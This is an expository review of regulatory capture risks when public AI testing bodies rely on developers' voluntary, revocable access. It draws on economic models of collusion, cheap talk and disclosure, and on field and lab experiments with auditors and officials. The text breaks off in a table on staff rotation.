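# Regulators' informal access to AI developers and the risk of capture

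## Informal access, capture and independence

Several governments have set up public bodies to test advanced AI systems for danger, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a testing centre in the US Commerce Department. These bodies get much of their information from the developers, the companies that train the systems, and often no law requires the developers to share it. Critics worry about regulatory capture, which roughly means that an overseer gradually comes to serve the firm it oversees. Economists and lawyers have debated capture for more than fifty years, mostly in older industries, and the debate over AI testing borrows their concepts.

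Suppose a developer gives a government testing team access to a new model three weeks before launch. The testers find that, with modest effort, they can get working help with a cyberattack from it, which contradicts the developer's draft safety report. They are free to publish this finding. But the developer's next model is due in four months, and if the company takes offence, the team will not get access to that model before the public does. The testers can work this out without being threatened. They might publish anyway, but they have a reason to soften the wording or to spend the next round of testing on questions less likely to embarrass the developer. Readers of the published findings would have trouble telling whether they had done either.

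Informal access is information, models, conversations or feedback that an AI developer gives a regulator by choice and can stop giving. Under formal access, such as an ordinary inspection, the law requires the developer to open its information, models or premises. Access under a signed agreement is still informal if the developer can withdraw without penalty.

### What a developer can give

Some safety work cannot start without the developer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists seven tasks for which only the developer of a leading model could take primary responsibility. One is giving models to government for testing before release.

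Access to a model lets outside testers choose what to test, whereas a published safety report contains only the tests that the developer chose to run and publish. Testers with access can repeat a surprising result, try attacks the developer didn't think of and, if the developer agrees, switch off the safeguards to see what the model could do for someone who bypassed them.

Internal documents add the history that published reports tend to leave out, such as an evaluation that went badly or when a manager first heard of a problem. Conversation takes less effort than either kind of document and is easy to undervalue. If an engineer mentions on the phone that the next model behaves oddly on long tasks, the testers learn what to look for, possibly months before there is any document to request.

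Outside assessors can also work inside a developer as embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's. They can watch whether staff follow the written safety procedure when a launch date is close. Even a short visit can matter. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was preparing to regulate tobacco in the 1990s, it had no authority to inspect cigarette plants, and nobody on the team drafting the rule had been inside one until the head of Philip Morris agreed to a tour.

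A firm can withhold its next model or refuse the next phone call, but it can't take back what it has already told a monitor (any person or body whose job is to find out and report whether a firm is acting safely). The pressure therefore falls on monitors who expect to need the firm again.

### Why regulators ask and why firms answer

Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) describe the tobacco tour in *Seeking Truth for Power*, a study of how US regulators get information from companies that would often prefer to keep it. They start from the premise that firms usually know more than the government about their own products, and that the government can seldom reproduce that knowledge by itself. FDA chemists spent weeks testing cigarettes for proof that manufacturers added nicotine, and found nothing useful. People inside the industry were a far better source.

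Legal power to demand information helps regulators less than one might expect. An agency needs a statute that grants this power, and it has to know what to ask for, since a firm that answers a subpoena rarely volunteers anything more. Incomplete answers are also harder to spot than missing ones. US law already required chemical companies to hand over their studies of toxic substances, with fines of up to $25,000 a day for failures to report, but when the Environmental Protection Agency offered a five-year amnesty for studies they had held back, the companies produced 11,000.

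Coglianese and colleagues use a small game to explain why firms would talk when regulators call. Two firms each hold information that would help a regulator write a stricter rule, and each decides whether to reveal it or stay silent. The payoffs are illustrative, with Firm A's listed first.

| What the firms do | Both firms have the same interests | Firm B can gain from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
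| Both stay silent | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Only A reveals | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Only B reveals | 0, 8 | 0, 11 |
| Both reveal | 6, 6 | 4, 6 |

Where the firms have the same interests, each does best by staying silent as long as the other does (10 against 8), so both stay silent unless one starts to doubt the other. In the right-hand column, B does better by talking, whether A stays silent (11 against 10) or talks (6 against 0). A expects B to talk, so it talks too and gets 4 instead of 0. The regulator's job is to find a firm like B, or to create one by increasing the payoff for talking.

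Some real firms have acted like Firm B. In the 1970s, makers of aerosol sprays opposed a ban on chlorofluorocarbon propellants until S.C. Johnson announced that it would stop using them. The company had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier, and its announcement revealed that a ban was feasible. Other firms talk to an agency because they deal with it constantly and need it to believe them, or because they hope to shape a rule they can't prevent. Many want news in return. One corporate vice president described his Washington staff's dealings with an agency as "almost like becoming joined at the hip".

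The article compares six ways of getting information, from subpoenas to public hearings, and rates only off-the-record contact highly both for exploiting differences between firms and for creating new incentives to talk. These ratings are judgements based on cases and interviews, not measurements. Coglianese and colleagues accept that closeness breeds bias, and they describe the design problem as keeping down the sum of two errors, the bias and the failure to get necessary information. They use "informal" to mean private and mostly undocumented, whereas informal access in the sense used above is access that the firm can withdraw. A private chat between a bank and an examiner with full legal powers is informal only in their sense, because the bank can't withdraw the examiner's access.

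Their argument applies to AI testing, but with two difficulties. First, a testing body that writes no rules has much less leverage than the regulators in the article, who can usually return a call slowly, leave a company out of a meeting or write a harsher rule. The article itself suggests that Philip Morris opened its doors to stave off regulation. It argues that repeated dealings keep firms honest because an agency that catches a deception can retaliate later. In AI testing, the testers may be the ones who worry about future dealings. Second, firms volunteer information most eagerly when it makes them look good, so a body that relies on what firms lend it may see a good deal of the careful developers and little of the rest.

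The part of a regulator's job at stake here is monitoring, which Van Loo (2019), in *Regulatory Monitors*, separates from writing rules and enforcing them, the two activities lawyers usually study. He defines a regulatory monitor as an agency actor whose core power is to obtain non-public information from businesses regularly, outside any legal investigation. Monitors get this information by visiting firms' premises and by requiring firms to submit reports. Sixteen of the nineteen largest US federal regulators have strong versions of both powers.

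When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, began examining financial firms, it sent enforcement lawyers along with the examiners. It dropped the practice after the industry objected and its own ombudsman warned that the lawyers were a barrier to free exchange. The thinking was that firms share more when they don't feel they are talking to a prosecutor. In many agencies, though, the same monitors can also file charges or settle cases, so even friendly conversations are backed by the threat of enforcement. A public AI body that depends on access developers lend voluntarily has a monitor's task but lacks what Van Loo treats as a monitor's core power.

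### What counts as capture

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic statement of capture theory, argues that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit, for example through barriers that keep competitors out. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies this argument to AI. He expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technology to general law. That conclusion doesn't easily apply to a body that only tests and reports. Such a body can't grant a developer a licence or subsidy, but it can still favour one by writing a lenient report or staying silent.

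*Regulatory Capture* (2006), Ernesto Dal Bó's review of the economic literature, notes that "capture" is used broadly for any process by which special interests affect what the state does, and narrowly for the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. The broad sense covers nearly all successful lobbying, so it is too loose to use as a diagnosis.

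In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued that people were diagnosing capture far too readily, and proposed a stricter test. Someone who alleges capture should first state what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute. They should then show that policy repeatedly moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. If this test is adapted to monitors, a monitor is captured when the regulated firm has brought about a lasting shift in the monitor's conduct away from the public interest and towards the firm's.

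Bribes and job offers are the familiar means. Two quieter ones probably matter more for AI testing.

Information capture occurs when a monitor relies on facts and analysis that the firm selects. Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the source of the term, describes companies burying an agency in technical material that nothing obliges them to filter, while public-interest groups drop out because they lack the resources to read it. Too little information can have the same effect. Coglianese and colleagues quote David Kessler, who ran the FDA during the tobacco inquiry, as recalling that "when the company gave us answers, we had no way to challenge them". An AI developer could largely decide what a small team can find out, either by swamping it with transcripts or by lending it one version of a model for one week.

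Cultural capture works through shared outlook, status and personal ties, without any exchange of favours. James Kwak described it in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's volume. He argued that regulators lean towards the views of people they see as their own kind, look up to or know socially, and offered this as a plausible partial explanation for US financial regulation before 2008. Cultural capture is hard to prove, because a regulator who has absorbed the industry's outlook will say much the same things as one who has come to agree with it after careful thought. A second source of data can correct a monitor's factual errors, but it will do little to change whose approval the monitor wants.

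Both kinds are hard to fit under the strict test, because regulators can come to share the industry's outlook, or get used to its figures, without anyone in the industry having planned it.

A regulator that changes its mind because a firm brings sound evidence has moved towards the firm but not away from the public interest, so this isn't capture. Coglianese and colleagues go further and say that some closeness to individual firms, of a kind that others might call capture, can be worthwhile if it yields information that improves the rules. But good evidence can also be selected evidence. A firm may show a regulator ten honest studies and withhold an eleventh, and whether the regulator has moved away from the public interest then depends on a study it has never seen.

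A regulator that goes easy on firms because it has too few inspectors fails the causation part of the test. The firms didn't cause the leniency, unless they lobbied to keep the budget small. The right remedy depends on whether the agency was captured, which would justify breaking it up, or short of people, which would justify hiring. Van Loo recounts that the US Interior Department did both after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. It dissolved the agency responsible, created three in its place and later doubled the number of offshore inspectors. A shortage can still lead to capture, though. Dickinson cites the argument that agencies without enough expertise must turn to industry experts for guidance, and those experts are well placed to choose what the agency sees.

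An agency that drops a finding against a firm on a minister's orders has failed the public, possibly to the firm's advantage. This is capture only if the firm was behind the order. If the minister wanted to protect a trade deal, any benefit to the firm was incidental.

Testers may soften a report because they want access to the next model, even if the developer has done nothing to pressure them. Under the strict definition, this becomes capture only when the developer acts, for example by delaying access after an unwelcome report or hinting that it might. The public loses the same information in either case, so dependence is a problem well before anyone can prove that a firm exploited it.

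### Independence from firms and from ministers

A monitor is independent if it can choose its questions, reach its findings and publish them without the consent of the firm or of ministers, so independence requires more than freedom from capture. Legal scholars in the United States traditionally focused on how well the law insulates an agency from the president. Van Loo cites Rachel Barkow's 2010 argument that they should look instead at design features that keep interest groups from capturing the agency.

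His own material suggests that monitors need both kinds of protection. The public can't observe most monitoring decisions and courts often can't review them, so a president who wants less regulation can reduce inspections without repealing a rule. Appointees in Donald Trump's first term moved to cut inspections of polluting factories, bank examinations and monitoring of offshore oil platforms.

The two pressures can also combine. A testing body may depend on developers for access to models and on a ministry for its budget, while the ministry seeks investment from the same developers. A company can then complain to the ministry, which can pass the complaint on to the testers as an instruction.

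Frances Kelsey faced this kind of informal pressure in 1961. About a month into her job as an FDA examiner, she received an application for thalidomide, a sleeping drug that people also took for morning sickness, and she kept demanding better clinical evidence than the agency usually required. The manufacturer contacted the FDA more than 46 times to speed up approval. It once complained to her immediate supervisor that a letter of hers was "somewhat libelous" and asked for pressure on her. Thalidomide killed or deformed an estimated 10,000 babies in Germany alone. Kelsey could hold out partly because the company couldn't sell the drug in the United States without her agency's approval. Congress later wrote into law reporting requirements of the kind she had sought. Van Loo points out that anyone who wants a faster approval process today would largely have to change the statute, whereas winning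 over one examiner might once have been enough.

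## What formal models say about monitors who depend on firms

Economists have been building mathematical models of monitors and the firms they watch since the 1980s. The modeller specifies who is involved and what each of them wants and knows, then works out what they would do if everyone pursued their own aims sensibly. The results can show what would be enough to make a monitor lenient, though not how often monitors become lenient in practice. Some quite ordinary arrangements are enough, even when nobody takes a bribe.

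Several of these models have three players: a firm, a monitor and a principal. The principal is the legislature, ministry or manager that appoints the monitor and acts on its reports.

### Collusion between monitor and firm

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) gives the example of an engineer who samples a worker's output for faulty pieces and reports the count to the boss, who can't check the pieces. If the worker has no way to reward the engineer, the boss can pay the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves him no reason to lie, and dock the worker's pay for faults. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two can report fewer faults and share the money they save in penalties. In this extreme example, the engineer's reports become worthless, and the boss would do better not to employ him.

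*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988; journal version 1991) applied the idea to a regulated monopoly. The firm's costs are either low or high, and Congress, the principal, decides what to pay it without knowing which. A low-cost firm can pretend that its costs are high and keep the extra money. Congress therefore relies on an agency that has some chance of finding proof of the firm's true costs. The agency can't forge proof, so it can lie only by claiming that it found none, and only a low-cost firm would pay it to do that.

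Congress can block the deal by rewarding the agency for proof that the firm's costs are low, as long as the reward is worth at least as much to the agency as anything the firm could offer. Suppose the firm would lose 10 if the proof came out, and the agency gets only half the value of what the firm spends on it, because favours are a less efficient way to transfer value than cash. The firm would spend at most 10, which is worth 5 to the agency, so a reward of 5 is enough. Rewards cost public money, though, so Congress also tries to reduce what the firm has at stake. It gives high-cost firms weaker incentives to cut their costs, which makes it less profitable for a low-cost firm to pose as one. As a result, the firm pays no bribe and the agency reports honestly, but the threat of collusion still leads to higher prices and less efficient production.

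The favours can take forms other than money. Laffont and Tirole list later jobs, personal relationships, pressure through elected officials and an industry's willingness not to criticise the agency in public. Early access to the next AI model would also fit. Laffont and Tirole also concluded that an interest group has more power when it wants Congress to stay uninformed. A group that wants the truth to come out has no reason to offer favours, since the agency already earns its reward by telling the truth.

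Rewarding a monitor for what it finds can backfire, however. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which the government requires AI companies to hire private regulators. Each regulator decides whether to pay for good testing tools and staff, and the companies see this choice before they decide how careful to be. If the government pays only for catching unsafe companies, a regulator good enough to deter unsafe behaviour catches nobody, so it earns nothing for its investment and has little reason to keep it up. In the model, it works better to pay regulators unless the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught. The government needs enough expertise of its own to discover these misses.

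For AI testing, the most important assumption in Laffont and Tirole's model is that the agency's chance of finding proof is fixed. They suggest thinking of it as "entirely determined by the agency's budget for investigation". Under informal access, the firm also affects that chance, because it decides which version of an AI model to lend and for how long. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) comes closer to this case by letting the supervisor accept a payment in advance to stop looking. In that paper's model, the principal can ignore the danger if supervision is likely to turn up information at low cost. A testing team with three weeks and a borrowed AI model probably doesn't meet that condition.

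The harm from collusion also depends on the kind of evidence a monitor reports. In *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, Kessler (2000) studied a supervisor who monitors a worker's effort and found that the possibility of collusion does not leave the principal worse off when the report consists of hard information. A transcript that another laboratory can reproduce is much closer to hard information than a judgement that a model's overall risk is "moderate", so a monitor that mostly reports judgements is more exposed to collusion.

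Courts won't enforce a secret bargain, so the two sides need another reason to trust each other. Tirole argued that long relationships supply one, and that this helps to explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants around. By contrast, Coglianese and colleagues argue that repeated dealings keep firms honest. They could both be right, since repetition helps people keep any bargain, including a bad one. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, add that a firm may prefer to offer jobs rather than bribes because jobs are public, so serving regulators can see that the firm looked after their lenient predecessors. Other testers would similarly be able to see a firm giving generous access to friendly ones.

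### Relying on what the firm knows

*A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) models a regulator and a firm that make no deal. Politicians pay the regulator to study whether the firm's costs are low or high. They can see whether they received a study but not how accurate it is. The regulator can do the study itself, at some expense, or pass on a less accurate one that the firm supplies for free.

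Suppose, again for illustration, that half of all firms have low costs, that the regulator's own study would cost 5 and be right 90 per cent of the time, and that the firm's study is right 60 per cent of the time. The politicians pay 5 either way, so the regulator forwards the firm's study and saves the 5. A result of "low costs" should have raised the politicians' confidence that the firm has low costs from 50 to 90 per cent, but now it justifies only 60. Without either asking the other for anything, the firm keeps more money because the information is vaguer, and the regulator has less work to do.

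The politicians could tie the regulator's pay to how well the regulation turns out, so that accuracy is worth the effort, but this gets expensive. In Agrell and Gautier's formula, the expected payment is at least the cost of the study divided by the gap in accuracy between the two studies. With the numbers above, that is 5 divided by 0.3, or about 17. If the firm's study were right 80 per cent of the time, it would be 50. Paying for independent data makes less sense as the firm's data improves, so even politicians who understand the situation may decide to tolerate the regulator's reliance on the firm.

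The firm supplies a study, even though information about its costs can only hurt it, because the regulator would otherwise produce a more accurate one. Without that threat, the firm would supply nothing. The more skilled the regulator, the more accurate the firm's study has to be to keep the regulator from doing its own. Analysts who could check a firm's figures are therefore useful even in years when they publish nothing of their own.

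This depends on the regulator being able to do its own study without the firm's permission. Before an AI model is released, a body that relies on the developer to lend it the model can't threaten to do such a study. After release, its staff can use the product like anyone else and compare its behaviour with what the developer told them. Developers will therefore probably take more care to describe accurately the models they are about to sell than those they keep for internal use.

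Agrell and Gautier offer examples from older industries. When the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration wrote its rule on vinyl chloride, it relied on an estimate by industry consultants that compliance would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was about $228 million to $278 million. In Sweden, the electricity regulator endorsed a voluntary service standard that the distributors' own association had written. When parliament later pressed for independent rules, the regulator proposed rules that reused the structure and amounts of the industry scheme. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because they were chosen to motivate it.

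Nolan McCarty's chapter *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013) covers the debate over financial reform after the 2007 crisis, and he developed a related model in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In the later model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm in a field so complex that the firm has most of the knowledge about what different policies would do. The agency can learn only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself.

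A simplified example, not McCarty's own, shows why this favours the firm. Suppose the firm's safety practice falls 2 points short of what the agency wants. The agency could impose a different practice, but it understands the field so poorly that it would miss its target by 3 points, with an equal chance of going too high or too low. If larger errors are worse, the agency does better to leave the firm alone. It would accept any shortfall under 3 points, so a firm that realises this can choose a practice that falls short by 2.9. If the field gets more complex and the agency's likely error grows to 5 points, the firm can fall short by nearly 5.

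The critical assumption in this example is that the agency can't build expertise independently of the firm, even though it is diligent and wants the right outcome. After the financial crisis, some reformers wanted to break up the large banks, while others wanted to give the agencies more capacity and powers. McCarty's premise makes the second approach look weaker, because extra staff won't help much if they can learn only from the firms. In AI, the premise is probably more accurate for some questions than others, because outsiders can learn a lot about how a released model behaves but much less about how the developer trained it or what went wrong along the way.

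Laurence Tai argues that some openness to influence can be useful. In the model in *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, an industry produces more information when it has some hope of winning the agency over. The principal's best choice is an agency that starts out more hostile to the industry than the principal is, but that the industry can sway by producing information that improves policy. Tai (2025), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, shows that an agency's policy preferences may let it get better information from an outside party than a political leader could. For the same reason, an AI testing body known to be hard to satisfy might get more careful evidence from developers, though a developer that was free to stop cooperating might not make the effort.

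### Avoiding complaints

Clare Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009) models regulators who want to serve the public but also to look competent. A squawk is a public complaint by the firm. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* describes three players in the model: a regulator, a firm and an evaluator, who might be a manager or a politician.

The regulator must be either tough or generous with a firm, and the firm knows when the regulator has chosen wrongly. If the regulator was too tough, the firm complains, and whoever evaluates the regulator learns of the mistake. The firm keeps quiet about mistakes in its favor. A regulator who doubts its own ability can therefore protect its reputation by being generous, even when the evidence favors toughness.

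Testers who are 70 per cent sure that a new model is dangerous can still protect their careers better by publishing a reassuring report. If they publish a warning, there is a 30 per cent chance that they are wrong and that the developer will prove it in public. A reassuring report is more likely to be wrong, at 70 per cent, but perhaps nobody except the developer will ever know. If accidents or outside researchers expose half of all wrongly reassuring reports, the risk of embarrassment from reassurance rises to 35 per cent, and the warning becomes the safer choice.

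The crucial assumption is that lenient mistakes stay hidden. That is less likely for a popular chatbot that thousands of people try to break than for a system that only the developer's staff use. The manufacturer's complaints about Frances Kelsey were squawks in Leaver's sense, but the harm in Germany eventually showed everyone that approving the drug would have been worse than delaying it.

Leaver tested her theory on the state commissions that set electricity prices in the United States. She found that commissions whose members served longer terms held more price reviews and that households there paid lower bills. This fits her account, because commissioners who don't soon need reappointment have less to fear from a complaint. Her evidence suggests that using short terms to guard against corruption, by keeping commissioners from getting too friendly with the companies, would make the problem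 worse. Agrell and Gautier think their mechanism can add to hers, because a regulator short of time has good reason to accept the firm's figures if the firm is likely to challenge any decision that departs from them.

### Talk and silence

Much informal access is conversation. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from an informed person with different interests, when that person can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. In the model, the listener can usually learn something, but only in rough categories, which get rougher as the two people's interests diverge.

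Suppose, as in their standard set-up, that the true risk of an AI model is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer knows the risk, and the regulator wants to set restrictions at that level. The developer wants restrictions that are 0.1 lower. If the regulator believed the developer's reports, a developer whose model had a risk of 0.7 would report 0.6. The regulator would learn to add 0.1, the developer would then lower its reports further, and the regulator could no longer infer the exact risk from them.

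A cruder report can still work. Suppose the developer calls the risk "low" if it is under 0.7 and "high" if it is over 0.7, and the regulator sets restrictions at the middle of the reported range, 0.35 or 0.85. A developer whose model has a risk of exactly 0.7 wants restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both. It prefers to say "low" when the risk is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. If the developer wanted restrictions only 0.05 below the risk level, instead of 0.1, three categories could work. If it wanted them 0.25 or more below, the regulator would learn nothing from its reports.

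"High" is the more informative message because it narrows the risk down to a range of 0.3, while "low" covers everything from 0 to 0.7. A warning from a developer therefore deserves more weight than a reassurance, since the developer has little to gain from making up a warning. Testers who rely on phone calls can believe an engineer who remarks that the next model behaves oddly, but they should be more doubtful when they are told that everything is fine.

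Crawford and Sobel's pessimism depends on the listener being unable to check anything. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, consider what happens when a firm can prove its claims. In their models, a seller can withhold evidence but can't falsify it, and the buyer knows that the seller has it. As a result, sellers disclose nearly everything.

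Suppose that every developer has a safety test score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each score equally common. The monitor assumes that a silent developer has the average score of all silent developers. If nobody published, the average would be 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 are above that, so they publish their scores. The average among those still silent falls to 2, so developers with a 3 publish. It then falls to 1.5, so developers with a 2 publish. Only developers with a 1 stay silent, and the monitor can infer their score. Economists call this process unravelling.

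This result is encouraging for a body without legal powers, because it can get the information without a subpoena as long as it assumes the worst about any firm that stays silent.

The monitor often can't tell whether a firm has anything to disclose, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose that half of the developers never ran the test, and that the monitor doesn't know which half. By the same steps as before, developers with a 3, 4 or 5 still publish, but those with a 1 or a 2 stay silent because the monitor can't distinguish them from developers that have no score. The monitor's best estimate for a silent developer is then about 2.6. The same problem arises with the withheld eleventh study, because a monitor can hold a missing study against a firm only if it has some reason to think that the study exists. A duty to run a particular test would help, because a developer could no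 longer claim that it had no score.

Unravelling can also fail because disclosure can do harm. A safe developer may have good reasons to keep a test private, for example if the details would help attackers or competitors, and an unsafe developer can give the same reasons. Unravelling can also fail if the developer doesn't care what the monitor thinks. Sellers in the 1981 models disclose because buyers who think badly of them pay less. A monitor that can neither withhold approval nor publish its doubts has no obvious way to penalize a developer it thinks badly of. If it does publish its doubts ("this company refused to show us its results, and we assume they were bad"), the developer may stop cooperating altogether in response.

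### Publishing a finding or keeping access

In this illustrative example with invented numbers, a testing body has found something that a developer would rather keep quiet. Publishing it is worth B = 10 units to the body's public mission, and access to the developer's models is worth V = 4 units in every future round of testing. The body discounts the future by a factor of d = 0.8 per round, so next round's access is worth 3.2 today and the following round's is worth 2.56. All future access together is worth dV/(1−d) = 3.2/0.2 = 16.

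Access continues if the body stays silent, but if it publishes, the developer ends access for good with probability p. By publishing, the body gains 10 and loses 16p on average, so it publishes only if p is below 0.625.

| Situation | p | V | Expected loss from publishing | What the body does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access depends on goodwill | 0.75 | 4 | 12 | Stays silent |
| A legal power makes access harder to end | 0.25 | 4 | 4 | Publishes |
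| A second source halves the value of the developer's access | 0.75 | 2 | 6 | Publishes |

The developer is just as likely to retaliate in the last row as in the first, but the body publishes anyway because it has less to lose.

Nobody in this example is corrupt, since the body wants only to serve the public and the developer hasn't offered it anything. The outcome depends on what the body believes p to be. If the testers wrongly believe that a developer is vindictive, they will stay silent even though the developer has done nothing to earn that reputation.

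In this model, a patient institution with a long-term mission is easier to pressure into silence, because it has more future access to lose. With a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.8, future access is worth 36, and the body stays silent whenever p is above about 0.28.

The body's reasoning overvalues access, though. Suppose that 3 of the 4 points that access is worth each round come from adverse findings the body expects to publish later. At the next adverse finding, the body will face the same choice with the same numbers and stay silent again, so it will never gain those 3 points. Access is therefore worth only 1 a round, or 4 in total, and the expected loss from publishing at p = 0.75 is 3 rather than 12. A body that foresaw its own silence would publish now.

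If the monitor still stayed silent, it would presumably value access for reasons the public doesn't share, such as keeping its researchers interested or having something to show ministers. The main exception is when testers privately warn the developer about a flaw and the developer fixes it. Access then does some good even though nobody outside hears about it. But if findings are neither published nor acted on, the public gets very little from access, however much the testers learn.

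## Experiments on auditors, inspectors and officials

The models show how an arrangement could make a monitor lenient, but experiments are needed to test whether it does. In the most informative experiment, researchers and the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who chose and paid the auditors of more than 200 factories, then compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

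### Factories and their auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm, whose staff visit three times, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to both the factory and the regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

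Regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audit reports were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. A reputation for leniency could win an auditor more customers, and leniency also saved the cost of laboratory tests, which were unnecessary when the result was agreed in advance.

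The experiment covered all 473 factories that were eligible for these private audits around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random and put them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund, not the factory, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
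- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these factories themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The other factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of those factories, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

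Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the legal limit for particulate matter in boiler smoke. The repeat measurements found that 59 per cent of factories exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent were just below the limit, at between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with only 19 per cent of the repeat readings. If factories had been aiming to stay just within the law, the repeat readings would have bunched there too. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

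The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm tended to report more pollution at factories under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come only from more honest firms signing up.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules than at the others. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their most extreme readings are capped. The reductions were mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's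 penalties, which gave the dirtiest factories the most to fear from accurate reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because every factory under the new rules got all four. The sample was too small to test them separately, and the researchers doubt that some of them would work alone. An auditor could take the higher pay and still misreport if nobody checked the readings, and checks would do less good if factories could still shop around for a lenient auditor.

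The experiment also provides some weaker evidence on individual changes. Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, interrupting a downward trend. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, although something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms whose work the colleges had recently checked also reported more accurately at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there as well. Extra income alone is unlikely to explain the greater accuracy under the new rules, since a firm working under both systems had that money whichever factory it visited. But the experiment doesn't show what payment from a common fund, which some people propose for AI evaluators, would achieve without the other three changes.

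### Inspectors who choose where to look

The same researchers also tested the effect of more frequent factory visits by the regulator's own inspectors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The regulator doubled its inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories, but compliance rose only slightly.

The programme increased the usual measures of regulatory activity. A 2014 working paper version of the study reported that factories in the group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters. According to the working paper, the average inspection in this group imposed about half as much cost on factories as an ordinary inspection, because random visits were less likely to reach the worst offenders.

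When the regulator decided for itself which factories to visit, half of them got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten. Duflo and colleagues used the experimental data to model how the regulator and the factories behave, then simulated what would happen if all the visits were assigned at random. They estimate that the visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have.

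This is the best experimental evidence for allowing inspectors informal judgement. An agency that replaced its inspectors' hunches with an even schedule might look fairer and be harder to capture, but it would catch less pollution. The threefold figure depends on the model, however, because nobody tested the two policies side by side. The regulator's information was also poor, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would have reduced pollution further.

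In the two Gujarat experiments, it helped to let the regulator choose which factories to inspect, but auditors had discretion over what to report, and many of them in effect sold favourable reports. An AI testing body could likewise use its discretion to follow up an engineer's offhand remark about a strange new behaviour, as long as somebody independent repeated a sample of the results it reported. But the Gujarat regulator could send inspectors to a factory it suspected, whereas a body with only informal access may be unable to investigate a developer it suspects.

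### Rotating officials

Tirole argued that long relationships help people trust each other to keep a secret bargain. In 1998, the German government ordered regular staff rotation in sensitive offices to guard against corruption, with hardly any evidence that it worked. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested whether rotation reduces corruption in a laboratory experiment at the University of Bonn, mostly with students.

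Each participant played either a firm or an official for thirty rounds. In each round, the firm could offer the official up to 9 talers, an invented currency, and the experimenter tripled any offer that the official accepted. The official then made either an honest decision, which gave both players 36 talers, or a harmful one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but cost each of the 16 other participants 3. If the firm offered 6 talers and paid a fee of 2, and the official accepted and chose the harmful decision, both ended the round with 48 talers and the other participants lost 48 between them. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 per cent chance that both players would lose everything they had earned. The instructions were worded neutrally and never mentioned bribery.

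Some firms faced the same official in every round, and others faced a randomly chosen one each time. An official who might not meet the firm again does best by keeping any money the firm offers and deciding honestly, so a firm that expects this should offer nothing.

| | Same official every round | New match every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered (talers) | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Rounds with a harmful decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |

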